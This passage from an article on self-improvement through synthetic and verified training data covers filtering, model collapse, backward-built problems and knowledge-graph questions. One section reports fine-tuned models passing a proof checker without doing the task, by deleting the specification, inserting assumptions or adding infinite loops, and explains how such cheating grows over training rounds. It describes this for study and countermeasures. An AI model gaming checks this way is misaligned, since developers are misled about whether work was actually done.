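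The result reversed on small textbook-style programs, where a student trained only on the first set proved 57% in one attempt, compared with 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. No Sonnet model had written any of the student's training data. Millions of checked examples made up for weak teachers on tasks where the teachers could find some proofs, but helped little on tasks where they could find none.

### Passing the check without doing the task

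Verus does not accept false proofs, but it can only prove the statement it receives. The fine-tuned models in the Rust study often passed by changing that statement. Some deleted the keyword that introduces the properties to be proved, which turned those properties into assumptions. Others inserted a command that made Verus assume the result. One program ended in an infinite loop. The code after the loop could never run, so Verus treated every claim about that code as proved.

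The researchers wrote a program to reject any proof that altered the specification or added assumptions, and newer versions of Verus require a proof that each loop ends. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* warns that without such filtering, a model will cheat more and more during training. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem honestly in 1% of its attempts and passes the check by cheating in another 1%. Half of the accepted solutions will be cheats, no matter how many samples the developer draws. A student trained on them will cheat more often than its teacher did, and the next round will start from that student.

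Unit tests are easier to satisfy by accident, because they try only some of the possible inputs. If every test of a sorting program uses a list without repeated numbers, a program that sorts but also deletes duplicates will pass. Such accidental passes raise $f$ in the formula, and they do the most harm on problems where correct programs are rare.

Costello and colleagues tried a deliberately loose version of such a check, training Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 programs that had each passed at least one test. They compared it with a model trained on 1,000 programs that had passed every test. On 140 competition problems, the one-attempt success rate was 0.70% for the loose-check model, 0.84% for the strict-check model, and 0.90% for the untrained model. Within 50 attempts, however, the loose-check model solved 12 problems, the strict-check model 10, and the untrained model 8. Accepting partly wrong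 programs may have preserved a wider variety of approaches, but these counts are too small to establish much.

A developer can miss this kind of damage if the final evaluation uses equally incomplete tests. If a student has learned to write programs that fail on duplicates, those programs will pass the final tests too, and the student's measured score will rise. To find the problem, the developer needs stricter tests than those used for training.

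### Model collapse

Without any check, repeated training on a model's own outputs can make each generation worse than the last, which researchers call model collapse. Part of the cause is that sampling can miss rare outputs. An output with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. If it doesn't appear, a student that copies those samples exactly will never produce it, and neither will any later generation trained only on the student's outputs. Small errors also build up. Mixing in real data, or adding each generation's data to the old data instead of replacing it, slows or limits the damage.

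Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, trained a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on its own GSM8K solutions for five rounds. Without a check, its accuracy on test problems fell from 21.9% to 15.3%. When they kept only solutions with right answers, as in STaR, accuracy rose to 37.1%, about the same as after one round of training on human-written solutions (36.9%).

#### How good does the check have to be?

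*Beyond Model Collapse* answers this for a simple case, in which every question has one of two labels, the supply of data is unlimited and the student is a linear classifier. If the teacher mislabels a share $p$ of the examples, training on the accepted ones succeeds when $p$ is below

$$p^\star = \frac{1}{1 + f/t}$$

and fails when it is above. (The original writes $\phi$ for $t$ and $\psi$ for $f$.) Rearranging the inequality gives $(1-p)\,t > p\,f$, which means that more than half of the accepted data must be correct. With unlimited data, the student learns whichever label is more common, so its accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% at that point.

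The teacher that was right 30% of the time has $p = 0.7$. When the check accepted 5% of wrong answers, the limit on $p$ was 0.95, well above 0.7. When the check accepted 40% of them, the limit was 0.704, and the training would only just succeed. With no check, the limit is 0.5.

The sharp jump depends on the idealised setting, in which errors behave like random noise in the labels. If wrong answers are scattered over many options, the right answer can be the most common one even when it makes up well under half of the data, as in the voting examples. But if the errors are concentrated on one kind of question, the student can learn the wrong answer to those questions even when most of the data is correct.

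A less idealised experiment used a teacher transformer trained on 200,000 correct examples to estimate the eigenvalues of small matrices. The teacher then labelled up to 10 million new matrices. A student trained on all 10 million without a check did worse than its teacher. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers also weakened the check by letting a random share of wrong answers through. The student began to beat its teacher when $p^\star$ reached about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting every right answer and 54% of the wrong ones. Even a check this weak can therefore help if its mistakes are random.

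Real checks have systematic errors, and a more capable model does not always make a better check. In a second experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and the researchers selected some of them for training. Selecting the summaries closest to human-written ones worked best. Selecting those to which a fine-tuned Llama-3 assigned the highest probability worked no better than choosing at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. A check's value depends on whether it separates the particular teacher's good outputs from its bad ones, and a summary can be good without resembling what Llama-3 would have written.

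More data can also make a biased check more harmful. In simulations with one imperfect check, a student trained on about 10,000 accepted examples did better than one trained on more. A plausible reason is that a moderate amount of data averages out random errors, but with much more data the student also learns the check's bias.

#### Adding a little weak data

Even a sound check can't supply correct answers to problems that the model never solves. Amin and colleagues studied what happens if a developer sends those problems to an outside source, such as a person or another model, that answers only a small share, $\beta$, of them correctly. Nobody filters the source's answers, so most of what it adds to the training data may be wrong.

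They proved that the process can still bring the model close to perfect accuracy on the training problems. Each round, the weak source gets at least a share $\beta$ of the remaining problems right. The model learns from those answers, so it now produces a right answer to those problems some of the time. Repeated sampling then finds the right answers, the check accepts them, and they come to outweigh the wrong ones in the data. The number of problems still without a right answer shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\beta$ per round. With a suitably small weight on the weak data, the number of rounds needed for an error rate $\varepsilon$ is at most about

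$$\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon) + 2}{\beta} + 1.$$

If the source is right 10% of the time, reaching 95% accuracy on 7,000 problems takes 58 rounds of about 170 samples per problem.

The theorem assumes a perfect check and a model that can exactly reproduce the frequencies in its training data. It also assumes that the source keeps answering correctly at the same rate on the remaining problems, which is doubtful if the source can solve only easy ones. The theorem covers only the training problems, so it does not guarantee any improvement on new ones.

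In the GSM8K experiment, the weak source was the original model. It had a fixed number of attempts and could concentrate them on the problems the student kept failing. After five rounds, test accuracy was 44.6%, compared with 37.1% for filtering alone. On a set of short Python programming tasks, the two methods scored almost the same on test problems, at 32.8% and 32.0%, perhaps because there were only 374 training tasks.

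#### Where repeated checking leads

The model in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* shows how a biased check can help at first and do harm later. A student estimates a list of numbers, $\theta$, whose true value is $\theta^\star$. It generates data from its current estimate, and the check accepts any example that lies close enough to what the check's own estimate, $\theta_c$, predicts. The student fits a new estimate to the accepted examples and repeats. Ignoring sampling noise, after $k$ rounds

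$$\lVert \theta_k - \theta_c \rVert \le \rho^{k}\, \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_c \rVert, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

The student converges on the check's estimate, which may differ from the truth. Suppose the truth is 10, the check's estimate is 10.5, the student starts at 8, and each round halves the student's distance from the check's estimate.

| Round | Student's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
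| 1 | 9.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9.88 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 10.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 10.34 | 0.34 |
| Eventually | 10.50 | 0.50 |

Two rounds would be best here. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would keep going, because the student's outputs pass the check more often in every round. The process would make a student that started at 10.2 worse, because that student was already closer to the truth than the check was. A stricter check makes the student converge faster, but to the same point.

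The researchers saw similar behaviour in a model that generated images of handwritten digits. It started with 500 real images and retrained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its outputs that a second network rated most realistic. It reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the second network had learned from those 60,000 images, so much of the generator's improvement came indirectly from real data. When the second network was trained on less data, the generator stopped improving early or began to get worse.

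### New ability, or likelier success?

Reinforcement learning against a check is closely related to filtering. Suppose the reward $r(y)$ is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for any other. The basic update for a model $\pi_\theta$ on one problem is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,] = \Pr(\text{accept}) \cdot \mathbb{E}\,[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid \text{accept}\,].$$

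The right-hand side is a step of supervised fine-tuning on the accepted outputs, scaled by how often the model succeeds. Neither method receives a training signal from problems the model never solves. This raises the question of whether such training can give a model new abilities or only make its existing successes more frequent.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mostly does the latter. They measured pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one or a few attempts, but with enough attempts the originals solved more problems.

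A toy case shows how both can be true. A model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score across the two problems rises from 16% to 45% with one attempt at each, but falls from 99% to 50% with 200 attempts at each.

Results from filtering partly agree. In the GSM8K experiment of Costello and colleagues, the first round raised the share of problems that Gemma-2-2B solved within 20 attempts from 76% to 83%. The next three rounds improved its single attempts by five points but added only one problem out of 500 to those it could solve in 20. The Python experiment by Amin and colleagues gives a starker example, measured on the training tasks:

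| Method | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| Filtering alone | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Filtering plus weak data | 69.0% | 84.0% |

Filtering nearly tripled the one-attempt score but did not change the 32-attempt score. The weak data did let the student solve more tasks within 32 attempts, but that data came from the original model, which at the start could make roughly 100 attempts at each unsolved task. The original model could therefore already solve those additional tasks in about 100 attempts.

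Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, provide evidence on the other side. They collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 attempts. After reinforcement learning on similarly hard problems, the model succeeded in 10.8% of its attempts at the collected problems. Some of this gain probably came from successes that were already possible but rare, rather than from a new ability, since a problem with a 2% success rate has a 52% chance of going unsolved in 32 attempts. When the researchers chose science problems by the same rule, the model succeeded in 1.5% of fresh attempts even before this training.

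Their next result is harder to explain as a fixed limit in the model. When more of the same reinforcement learning brought no further gain, they had a second copy of the model read each failed solution and describe what was wrong, and then the first copy tried again. The reward still depended only on the final answer. After this training, the model solved more problems on the first attempt, with no feedback at test time. Its success rate rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on somewhat easier ones.

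The copy that gave the feedback had learned to do so by imitating a version of itself that could see reference solutions, which brought in outside information. But a variant in which the model criticised its own work without ever seeing a reference solution achieved most of the same gain. Its first-attempt score across both groups of problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% for the full method. The plateau was therefore a limit of the training method, and Qwen3-8B could still learn more from the same kind of problems.

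Pass@$k$ becomes less trustworthy as $k$ grows. If a model has a 1% chance of guessing a numerical answer, 256 attempts will include a correct guess 92% of the time. An original model with varied outputs may therefore seem to solve many problems it cannot reason through, which would exaggerate its advantage at large $k$. Formal proofs largely avoid this difficulty, as long as the model cannot alter the statement it has to prove.

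The two sides also define ability differently. Li and Liu ask whether a model can produce a behaviour within a realistic budget. By that test, a solution that goes from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in three would be new in practice. It would not be new to someone who asks whether the original model gave it any probability at all. Qu's experiments with combined skills fit either definition, since reinforcement learning began to work only after a few worked examples of combinations had made success possible.

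If a developer can still run the check after training, the untrained teacher can outperform the student. After four rounds of training, Gemma-2-2B solved 57.6% of its GSM8K problems in one attempt. The untrained model would have solved 76% with 20 attempts per problem and an answer key to pick out the right one. The trained model needs neither the extra attempts nor the key, an advantage that matters most on new problems where no answer key exists.

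## What if each problem is built from its answer?

Filtering gets nothing from problems that the teacher never solves. A developer can sometimes avoid this limit by starting from an answer and constructing a problem to fit it. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in a moment, but recovering them from their product can be infeasible. A program that can only multiply can therefore write factoring exercises with correct answers, even though it can't solve them.

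Calculus offers a case simple enough to do by hand. Integration can take ingenuity, and some functions, such as $e^{x^2}$, have no integral that the usual functions can express. Differentiation follows fixed rules that always work. Choose a function, say $F(x) = x^2 \sin x$, and differentiate it:

$$F'(x) = 2x\sin x + x^2\cos x$$

A computer can then store the pair in reverse, with $2x\sin x + x^2\cos x$ as the question and $x^2\sin x$ as the answer. This produces a correct integration exercise without any integration, and the computer can repeat the process with millions of random functions.

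The question must not give the answer away. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, give the example of a polynomial built from the roots 3, 5 and 7. A student can read these roots from the factored form, $2(X^2+1)(X-3)(X-5)(X-7)$, but has to find them if the question shows the expanded form, $2X^5 - 30X^4 + 144X^3 - 240X^2 + 142X - 210$.

### Integrals

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used differentiation to make 40 million integration exercises for a small transformer. On 500 new problems built the same way, the model's first answer was right 98.4% of the time. The commercial program Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. One function that the transformer integrated, and Mathematica and Matlab did not, was

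$$\frac{16x^3 - 42x^2 + 2x}{\sqrt{-16x^8 + 112x^7 - 204x^6 + 28x^5 - x^4 + 1}}.$$

The polynomial under the root equals $1 - (4x^4 - 14x^3 + x^2)^2$, and the integral is $\sin^{-1}(4x^4 - 14x^3 + x^2)$. Mathematica could solve the problem once someone had rewritten it in that form.

The comparison favoured the transformer because the test problems came from the same generator as its training data. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) also objects that such generators produce training and test problems that are far too similar. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) notes that the reported scores count timeouts and wrong answers as the same kind of failure, although wrong answers should come only from the transformer. Differentiating a wrong answer usually exposes the error.

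### Stable systems

Integration already had good algorithms. Alfarano and colleagues chose a problem with no known general method, which is to show that a dynamical system is stable. A dynamical system is a set of equations, $\dot x = f(x)$, for how quantities change over time, and it is stable around a resting point if small disturbances stay small. In 1892 Lyapunov proved that a system is stable around 0 if there is a function $V$, similar to energy, with these properties:

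$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \text{ and } \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)\le 0 \text{ for } x\neq 0, \qquad V(x)\to\infty \text{ as } \lVert x\rVert\to\infty$$

The condition on $\nabla V \cdot f$ means that $V$ never increases as the system moves. Existing algorithms find such functions only for some small polynomial systems.

Alfarano and colleagues build a problem backwards by starting with $V$ and constructing a system $f$ that never moves uphill on it. They multiply the components of the downhill motion $-\nabla V$ by random non-negative factors, then add motion that leaves $V$ unchanged. If they simply used $f = -\nabla V$, recovering $V$ would only require integration.

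Here is a small example that follows their recipe. Let $V = x^2 + 2y^2$, which has the gradient $(2x, 4y)$. The direction $(-2y, x)$ is sideways, because $2x(-2y) + 4y(x) = 0$. Multiply the first part of the downhill motion by $x^2$, then add $y$ times the sideways direction:

$$\dot x = -2x^3 - 2y^2, \qquad \dot y = -4y + xy$$

Along any path, $V$ changes at the rate $-4x^4 - 16y^2$, which is never positive. The student gets only the two equations and has to find $V$.

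Even then, the equations can contain clues to the answer. A standard way of choosing sideways directions gives them unit length, which leaves the length of the gradient visible in the equations. Alfarano and colleagues dropped the unit-length requirement and simplified the equations to remove such clues.

They trained transformers on a million polynomial systems built this way, plus 300 examples from a conventional solver. They trained others on a similar mixture that included non-polynomial systems. They then tested the transformers on random systems, after removing those with an obvious instability. For comparison, they trained another transformer on only the solver's examples. The solver's examples used barrier functions, a weaker version of Lyapunov functions that may be zero away from the resting point. The table shows how often each method found a Lyapunov function.

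| Random systems | Mostly backward-built data | Solver's examples only | Conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2–3 equations | 11.8% | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| Polynomial, 2–5 equations | 10.1% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Non-polynomial, 2–3 equations | 12.7% | – | – |

Many random systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function, so nobody knows how close these figures are to the maximum. Compared with the polynomial results, the non-polynomial ones are less certain, because their checks were numerical or covered only a region around the resting point.

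On the smallest systems, the transformer trained only on a solver's answers did as well as the one trained with backward-built data, and it found about ten times as many functions as a solver of the same type. Backward construction was therefore not needed to outperform the solver on these systems. It helped more on larger systems, and it made training possible on non-polynomial systems, for which no solver could produce answers.

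### Geometry proofs

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* introduced AlphaGeometry in 2024 and trained it on data from a symbolic deduction engine. This program applies the rules of geometry until it has derived everything it can from a diagram. It makes no logical mistakes, but it can't finish a proof that needs a point or line the problem doesn't mention. Olympiad proofs often depend on adding one, called an auxiliary construction.

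Working backwards produces examples of this step. Suppose a generator draws a triangle $ABC$ with $AB = AC$ and marks $D$, the midpoint of $BC$. The engine derives that triangles $ABD$ and $ACD$ are congruent, so the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal. That conclusion becomes the theorem. Its proof uses $D$ but its statement doesn't mention it, so the generator leaves $D$ out of the question and stores it as part of the answer. The engine didn't have to discover $D$, because $D$ was in the diagram from the start.

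A language model trained on millions of these examples learned to suggest constructions. When the engine got stuck on a new problem, the model added a point and the engine tried again. Together they solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, close to the average gold medallist's score.

The trained model's contribution is less clear. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random also solved 25 of the 30, and that hand-written rules for choosing points solved 28. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports solving 27 by combining AlphaGeometry with an older algebraic method. However, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes a system that solved all 30, and credits a trained component with solving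 the two hardest.

A year after AlphaGeometry, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that its direct successor solved 84% of the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original. The successor uses a language model with the architecture of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The small specialised transformers for integrals and stable systems are also now mainly of historical interest, but developers still use the method behind them, especially for software.

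### Bugs with a known repair

A repair problem can be built by changing a program that passes all its tests until a test fails. The original code is then a known repair, and the tests can check any other repair that a student proposes.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) made about 50,000 such tasks from 128 public Python projects for $1,360. The researchers asked language models to insert bugs, had models rewrite functions from their descriptions, made random edits by rule, and undid changes by human developers. Between 34% and 56% of the candidates from these methods broke at least one previously passing test, and the researchers discarded the rest. They also combined small bugs into larger ones. A language model then wrote a bug report for each task.

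A known repair does not show the steps that lead to it, such as searching the code, reproducing the failure and testing possible fixes. To get examples of those steps, Yang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the tasks and kept its successful attempts, which is ordinary filtering. Their 32-billion-parameter student rose from 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Claude scored 58.2%, so the student did not exceed its teacher.

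*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a model without a stronger teacher. A single 32-billion-parameter model was trained by reinforcement learning both to insert bugs into real software projects and to repair them. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The same base model gained less when it trained on issue descriptions and tests from people. The trained model therefore outperformed the earlier version of itself that had written the first bugs. The projects supplied outside information, since people had written their code and change history.

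The reward for a bug depended on the share $s$ of repair attempts that succeeded:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ -1 & \text{if the bug fails the validity checks} \end{cases}$$

The reward was 0.82 for a bug that the model repaired in 10% of attempts and 0.10 for one that it repaired in half. This scheme was meant to produce bugs that were difficult but possible to fix. Surprisingly, a simpler reward for any valid bug worked almost as well, perhaps because a few attempts give only a noisy estimate of the repair rate $s$.

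The instructions for making bugs mattered more. When simply told to make a bug, the model tended to change a single line, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Training worked better when the model removed large pieces of code, and best when it also undid changes from the project's history.

### Questions that come with an answer program

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2026) uses a related method for mathematics questions. A language model, GPT-5, turns an existing problem into a template with blanks, a generator that fills the blanks, and a program that computes the answer. Suppose Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. The template replaces these numbers with $n$ and $k$, the generator chooses their values, and the program returns $n - k$. In a harder version, Alice then buys $m$ more apples and the program returns $n - k + m$.

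The question and the answer both come from the numbers that the generator picks, so the answer does not strictly come first here. The benefit is still similar, because GPT-5 never has to solve the new problems, although it does have to write a correct program.

For versions that keep the original calculation, the program must reproduce the known answer when given the original numbers. Experts checked 220 of these problems from competition sets and accepted them all, although 11 only restated the original.

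Harder versions have no known answer to match, so GPT-5 judges five proposed answers to each one. Two are the program's answer and three are altered copies, and the problem passes if GPT-5 classifies at least four correctly. Experts accepted only 75% of the 2,299 harder problems at first, and 95% after repairs. The faults included questions with two possible readings and programs that mishandled boundary cases. A developer who trained on the harder problems without an audit would include many faulty ones.

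Cheng and colleagues built VeRA mainly to test models, but its programs can also label training data. They note that code must be able to compute the answer, which rules out proofs and most questions about concepts or common sense. They also note that GPT-5 was the only model that wrote and judged the harder problems.

Nor does the method make every problem harder. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 84.9% to 68.7% on problems from a 2024 American competition, but rose from 31.8% to 44.6% on AMO-Bench, a difficult olympiad set. Across four sources, accuracy on the new problems was roughly

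$$30 + 0.47 \times \text{accuracy on the originals (in \%)}.$$

The two accuracies are equal at about 57%, so the method tends to make easier sets harder and harder sets easier. One likely reason is that when code can compute a problem's answer, a solver can often find it by trying all the cases. The judge also rejects many of the hardest problems because it cannot tell their right answers from wrong ones.

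### Constructed problems differ from real ones

A correct exercise may still be unlike the problems that a student will meet later. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that a generator picks the answer $s$, and $q(x \mid s)$ the probability that it then builds the problem $x$. The problem's share of the training data is

$$P(x) = \sum_{s \text{ solves } x} p(s)\, q(x \mid s).$$

How often a problem appears in the data therefore depends on how often the generator picks its answer, not on how common the problem is in practice. For example, integrating $x^3 \sin x$ is an ordinary textbook exercise, but it would be rare in the data because a random generator would almost never pick the answer, $-x^3\cos x + 3x^2\sin x + 6x\cos x - 6\sin x$.

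Lample and Charton measured the effect by making a second set of exercises forwards, generating random functions and keeping those that SymPy, a free algebra program, could integrate. These questions averaged 19 symbols and their answers 50. In the backward-built set, questions averaged 70 symbols and answers 21. The table counts a problem as solved if any of a model's 50 best candidate answers was right.

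| Training data | Forward-built problems | Backward-built problems |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-built | 27.5% | 99.7% |
| Backward-built and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| Backward-built, by parts and forward-built | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| Forward-built | 96.2% | 17.2% |

A model with almost perfect accuracy on the kind of problem it was trained on solved barely a quarter of the others. It had learned, among other things, that integrals tend to be shorter than the functions they come from.

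The "by parts" exercises reduce this bias without a solver. If $F$ and $G$ have the derivatives $f$ and $g$, then

$$\int Fg = FG - \int fG.$$

Integration by parts gives the integral of $Fg$ whenever the data already contains the integral of $fG$, where $f$ and $g$ are the derivatives of $F$ and $G$. With $F = x$ and $G = \sin x$, the known integral of $\sin x$ yields $\int x\cos x\,dx = x\sin x + \cos x$. Exercises made this way tend to have short questions and longer answers.

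Forward construction is also biased, because it keeps only problems the solver can solve. SymPy solved 30% of the backward-built test problems. A model trained only on SymPy's answers solved 17.2%, but it integrated some functions that SymPy could not.

#### A few realistic examples can help a lot

The stability problem shows a similar gap. The transformer trained only on backward-built polynomial systems scored 99% on new systems of the same kind. On systems labelled by a solver, it scored 73% when the answer was a Lyapunov function and 35% when the answer was a barrier function. Alfarano and colleagues then added a few of the solver's barrier examples to the million backward-built ones.

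| Barrier examples added | Lyapunov test | Barrier test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 35% |
| 30 | 75% | 61% |
| 300 | 83% | 89% |
| 3,000 | 85% | 93% |

The three hundred examples were only 0.03% of the training data. Finding barrier functions is a slightly different task, so part of the jump from 35% to 89% may have come from learning what sort of answer the test accepted. The rise from 73% to 83% on the Lyapunov test is better evidence that the examples also compensated for the mismatch. The effect depends on which examples a developer adds. A hundred Lyapunov examples from the solver raised the Lyapunov score to 82%, but the barrier score fell to 29%.

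#### Realistic bugs

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found that the mismatch grew during training. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote bugs and repaired them, checked only by unit tests, which can detect that a program is broken but not whether anyone would plausibly have broken it that way. The model kept improving on its own bugs, but its success on more realistic ones rose at first and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited.

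They then added 900 reference bugs from people and language models. The model was trained to repair these as well as its own, and got a higher reward for writing bugs that resembled them. The average repair rate rose from 29.1% to 36.1%, and even 50 reference bugs helped somewhat. Most of the gain was on errors made by language models. On bugs that people had inserted, the rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, or about two tasks out of 127.

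Wei and colleagues also used self-play, but their model improved on real issues throughout training. This may be because their best method worked in whole projects and drew on real past changes, while Choi and colleagues allowed any edit to a single function.

Bugs that arise by accident also seem to make better training data than deliberate ones. In the SWE-smith experiments, a small student scored 5.7% after training on bugs a model had inserted on purpose. It scored 8.8% when the bugs came from failed attempts to rewrite a function, and 9.2% when they came from undoing human changes. *BugPilot* (2025) had coding agents add new features and collected the cases where they broke something by mistake. A student trained on these bugs did 2% better than one trained on deliberate bugs, with half as many examples.

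In *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead trained a bug-writing model on 13,407 real repairs in reverse. When software engineers compared its bugs with real ones, they picked the artificial bug 61% of the time as the more likely to occur in practice. A perfect imitation should score about 50%, so the bugs evidently look typical without matching the real distribution. Coding agents also found these bugs harder to repair than earlier synthetic ones, but Yang and colleagues found no clear link between a task's difficulty and its value for training. A more direct test is whether a student improves on unseen real issues. That improvement is the stated goal of *SWE-growth* (2026), which builds new bugs from tasks the student has just failed.

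#### A mismatch that no generator can remove

For some problems, part of the mismatch is unavoidable. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) considers NP-hard problems, such as deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving these problems. Under a common assumption in computer science, NP ≠ coNP, the paper proves that every efficient generator of correctly labelled examples misses part of the problem, and that the part it covers is strictly easier than the whole.

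A generator's random choices are a proof of the label, because anyone can rerun the generator with the same choices and confirm that it produces that formula with that label. If a generator could produce every formula that has no solution, each of those formulas would have a short proof that it has none, which the assumption rules out. More data from the same generator cannot supply the formulas it misses.

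However, an application may not need a model that handles the whole problem. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) builds labelled formulas without a solver and matches them to those a particular application produces. The paper reports much faster data generation and more accurate models.

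## What does a knowledge graph add that the teacher lacks?

Building a problem from its answer requires a supply of correct answers. These can come from differentiation rules in calculus or working code in software, but no program can compute why a patient's cholesterol has risen. In medicine, a developer can instead start from a knowledge graph compiled by experts. The graph stores facts as triples, such as (mitotane, may cause, high cholesterol), which connect into paths of one or more hops.

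Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, used such paths to train QwQ-Med-3, a 32-billion-parameter medical model. On their own benchmark, it outscored OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of its teachers, since it had written the reasoning in the training data.

### From a path to a training example

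The graph combined part of the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies, with DrugBank, a drug database. It had 9,958 entities and 44,561 triples.

To make a question, the pipeline first picked a starting entity, favouring those it had used least. It chose entity $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1/(f_i+1)}{\sum_j 1/(f_j+1)},$$

where $f_i$ is the number of times the entity had already appeared. An entity that had never appeared was therefore ten times as likely to be the starting point as one that had appeared nine times. The pipeline then chose a length of one, two or three hops and followed random links, without returning to any entity.

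Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller Google model, received the path and wrote a short patient history with a four-option question. Gemini 2.5 Pro then received the question and the path and wrote reasoning that led to the answer. The researchers instructed it not to mention that it had the path. Two graders, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether the answer and the reasoning followed from the path, and only items that both approved entered the training set. The researchers fine-tuned QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 24,000 of these items.

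One published path links adrenal cortical carcinoma, a rare cancer, to mitotane, a drug that treats it, and links mitotane to high cholesterol. In the question built from this path, a woman receives standard treatment for the cancer and her cholesterol rises despite a low-fat diet. The right answer is a side effect of her medication. The question never mentions mitotane, so a model without the path has to recall both links, while a model given the path only has to describe a patient who fits it.

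The graph's advantage grows with the length of the path. If a model recalls each link with probability $q$, independently of the others, it recalls a whole $n$-hop path with probability $q^n$. At $q = 0.8$, it recalls 51% of three-hop paths. A teacher that is given the path doesn't need to recall any of its links. The student has no path at test time, but if training raised its recall of each link to 90%, it would recall 73% of three-hop paths.

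### Scores inside and outside the graph

The benchmark, ICD-Bench, is named after the International Classification of Diseases. Its 3,675 questions, 245 in each of 15 areas of medicine, are built from paths of two to five hops. QwQ-Med-3 led in every area. Its advantage over o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearest for less common conditions, such as congenital abnormalities.

The results on outside benchmarks were much closer. In the table, both QwQ models answered each question several times and gave their most common answer.

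| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | QwQ-Med-3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87.1% | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| PubMedQA | 78.0% | 78.2% | – |
| MedMCQA | 71.6% | 73.3% | 72.6% |
| Medical parts of MMLU | 91.6% | 92.9% | 92.0% |

The training raised scores by a point or two on two benchmarks, barely changed the score on a third, and lowered the MedQA score by nearly two points. QwQ-Med-3 scored about the same as the model that had written its questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller model related to o3, beat QwQ-Med-3 on all three benchmarks for which the paper gives o4-mini's score, with 94.0% on MedQA, 79.6% on MedMCQA and 94.0% on MMLU.

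Dedhia and colleagues argue that these exams mostly test recall, while ICD-Bench tests whether a model can combine facts. That may be part of the explanation, but ICD-Bench also came from the same graph, question writer and graders as the training data, so QwQ-Med-3 had practised on thousands of questions in the same style. The experiments compared mixtures of paths, and three-hop paths trained a better model than one-hop paths. They did not include a student trained on questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote without a graph. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the graph's contribution from the benefit of imitating Gemini and getting used to the format.

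Voting also favoured the student. QwQ-Med-3 could answer each question up to 16 times, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered once. The advantage was probably small, since voting raised QwQ-Med-3's scores on the outside benchmarks by only two to three points. The untrained QwQ-32B also used voting on ICD-Bench and still did much worse.

A third concern is overlap between the training and test questions. The researchers removed training questions whose path exactly matched a test path, but allowed the two sets to share parts of paths because they wanted the student to learn individual facts and recombine them. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, later checked the effect on a similar model, which scored 82.0% on test questions that shared no triple with the training set and 78.4% on those that shared a chain of three. The second group had only about 37 questions,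 so the difference means little, but there is no sign that the model relied on memorized chains.

QwQ-Med-3's lead over the untrained QwQ-32B was widest on the hardest questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers measured difficulty by how often QwQ-32B failed, so QwQ-32B was bound to score near zero on the hardest ones.

### How much of an answer comes from the path?

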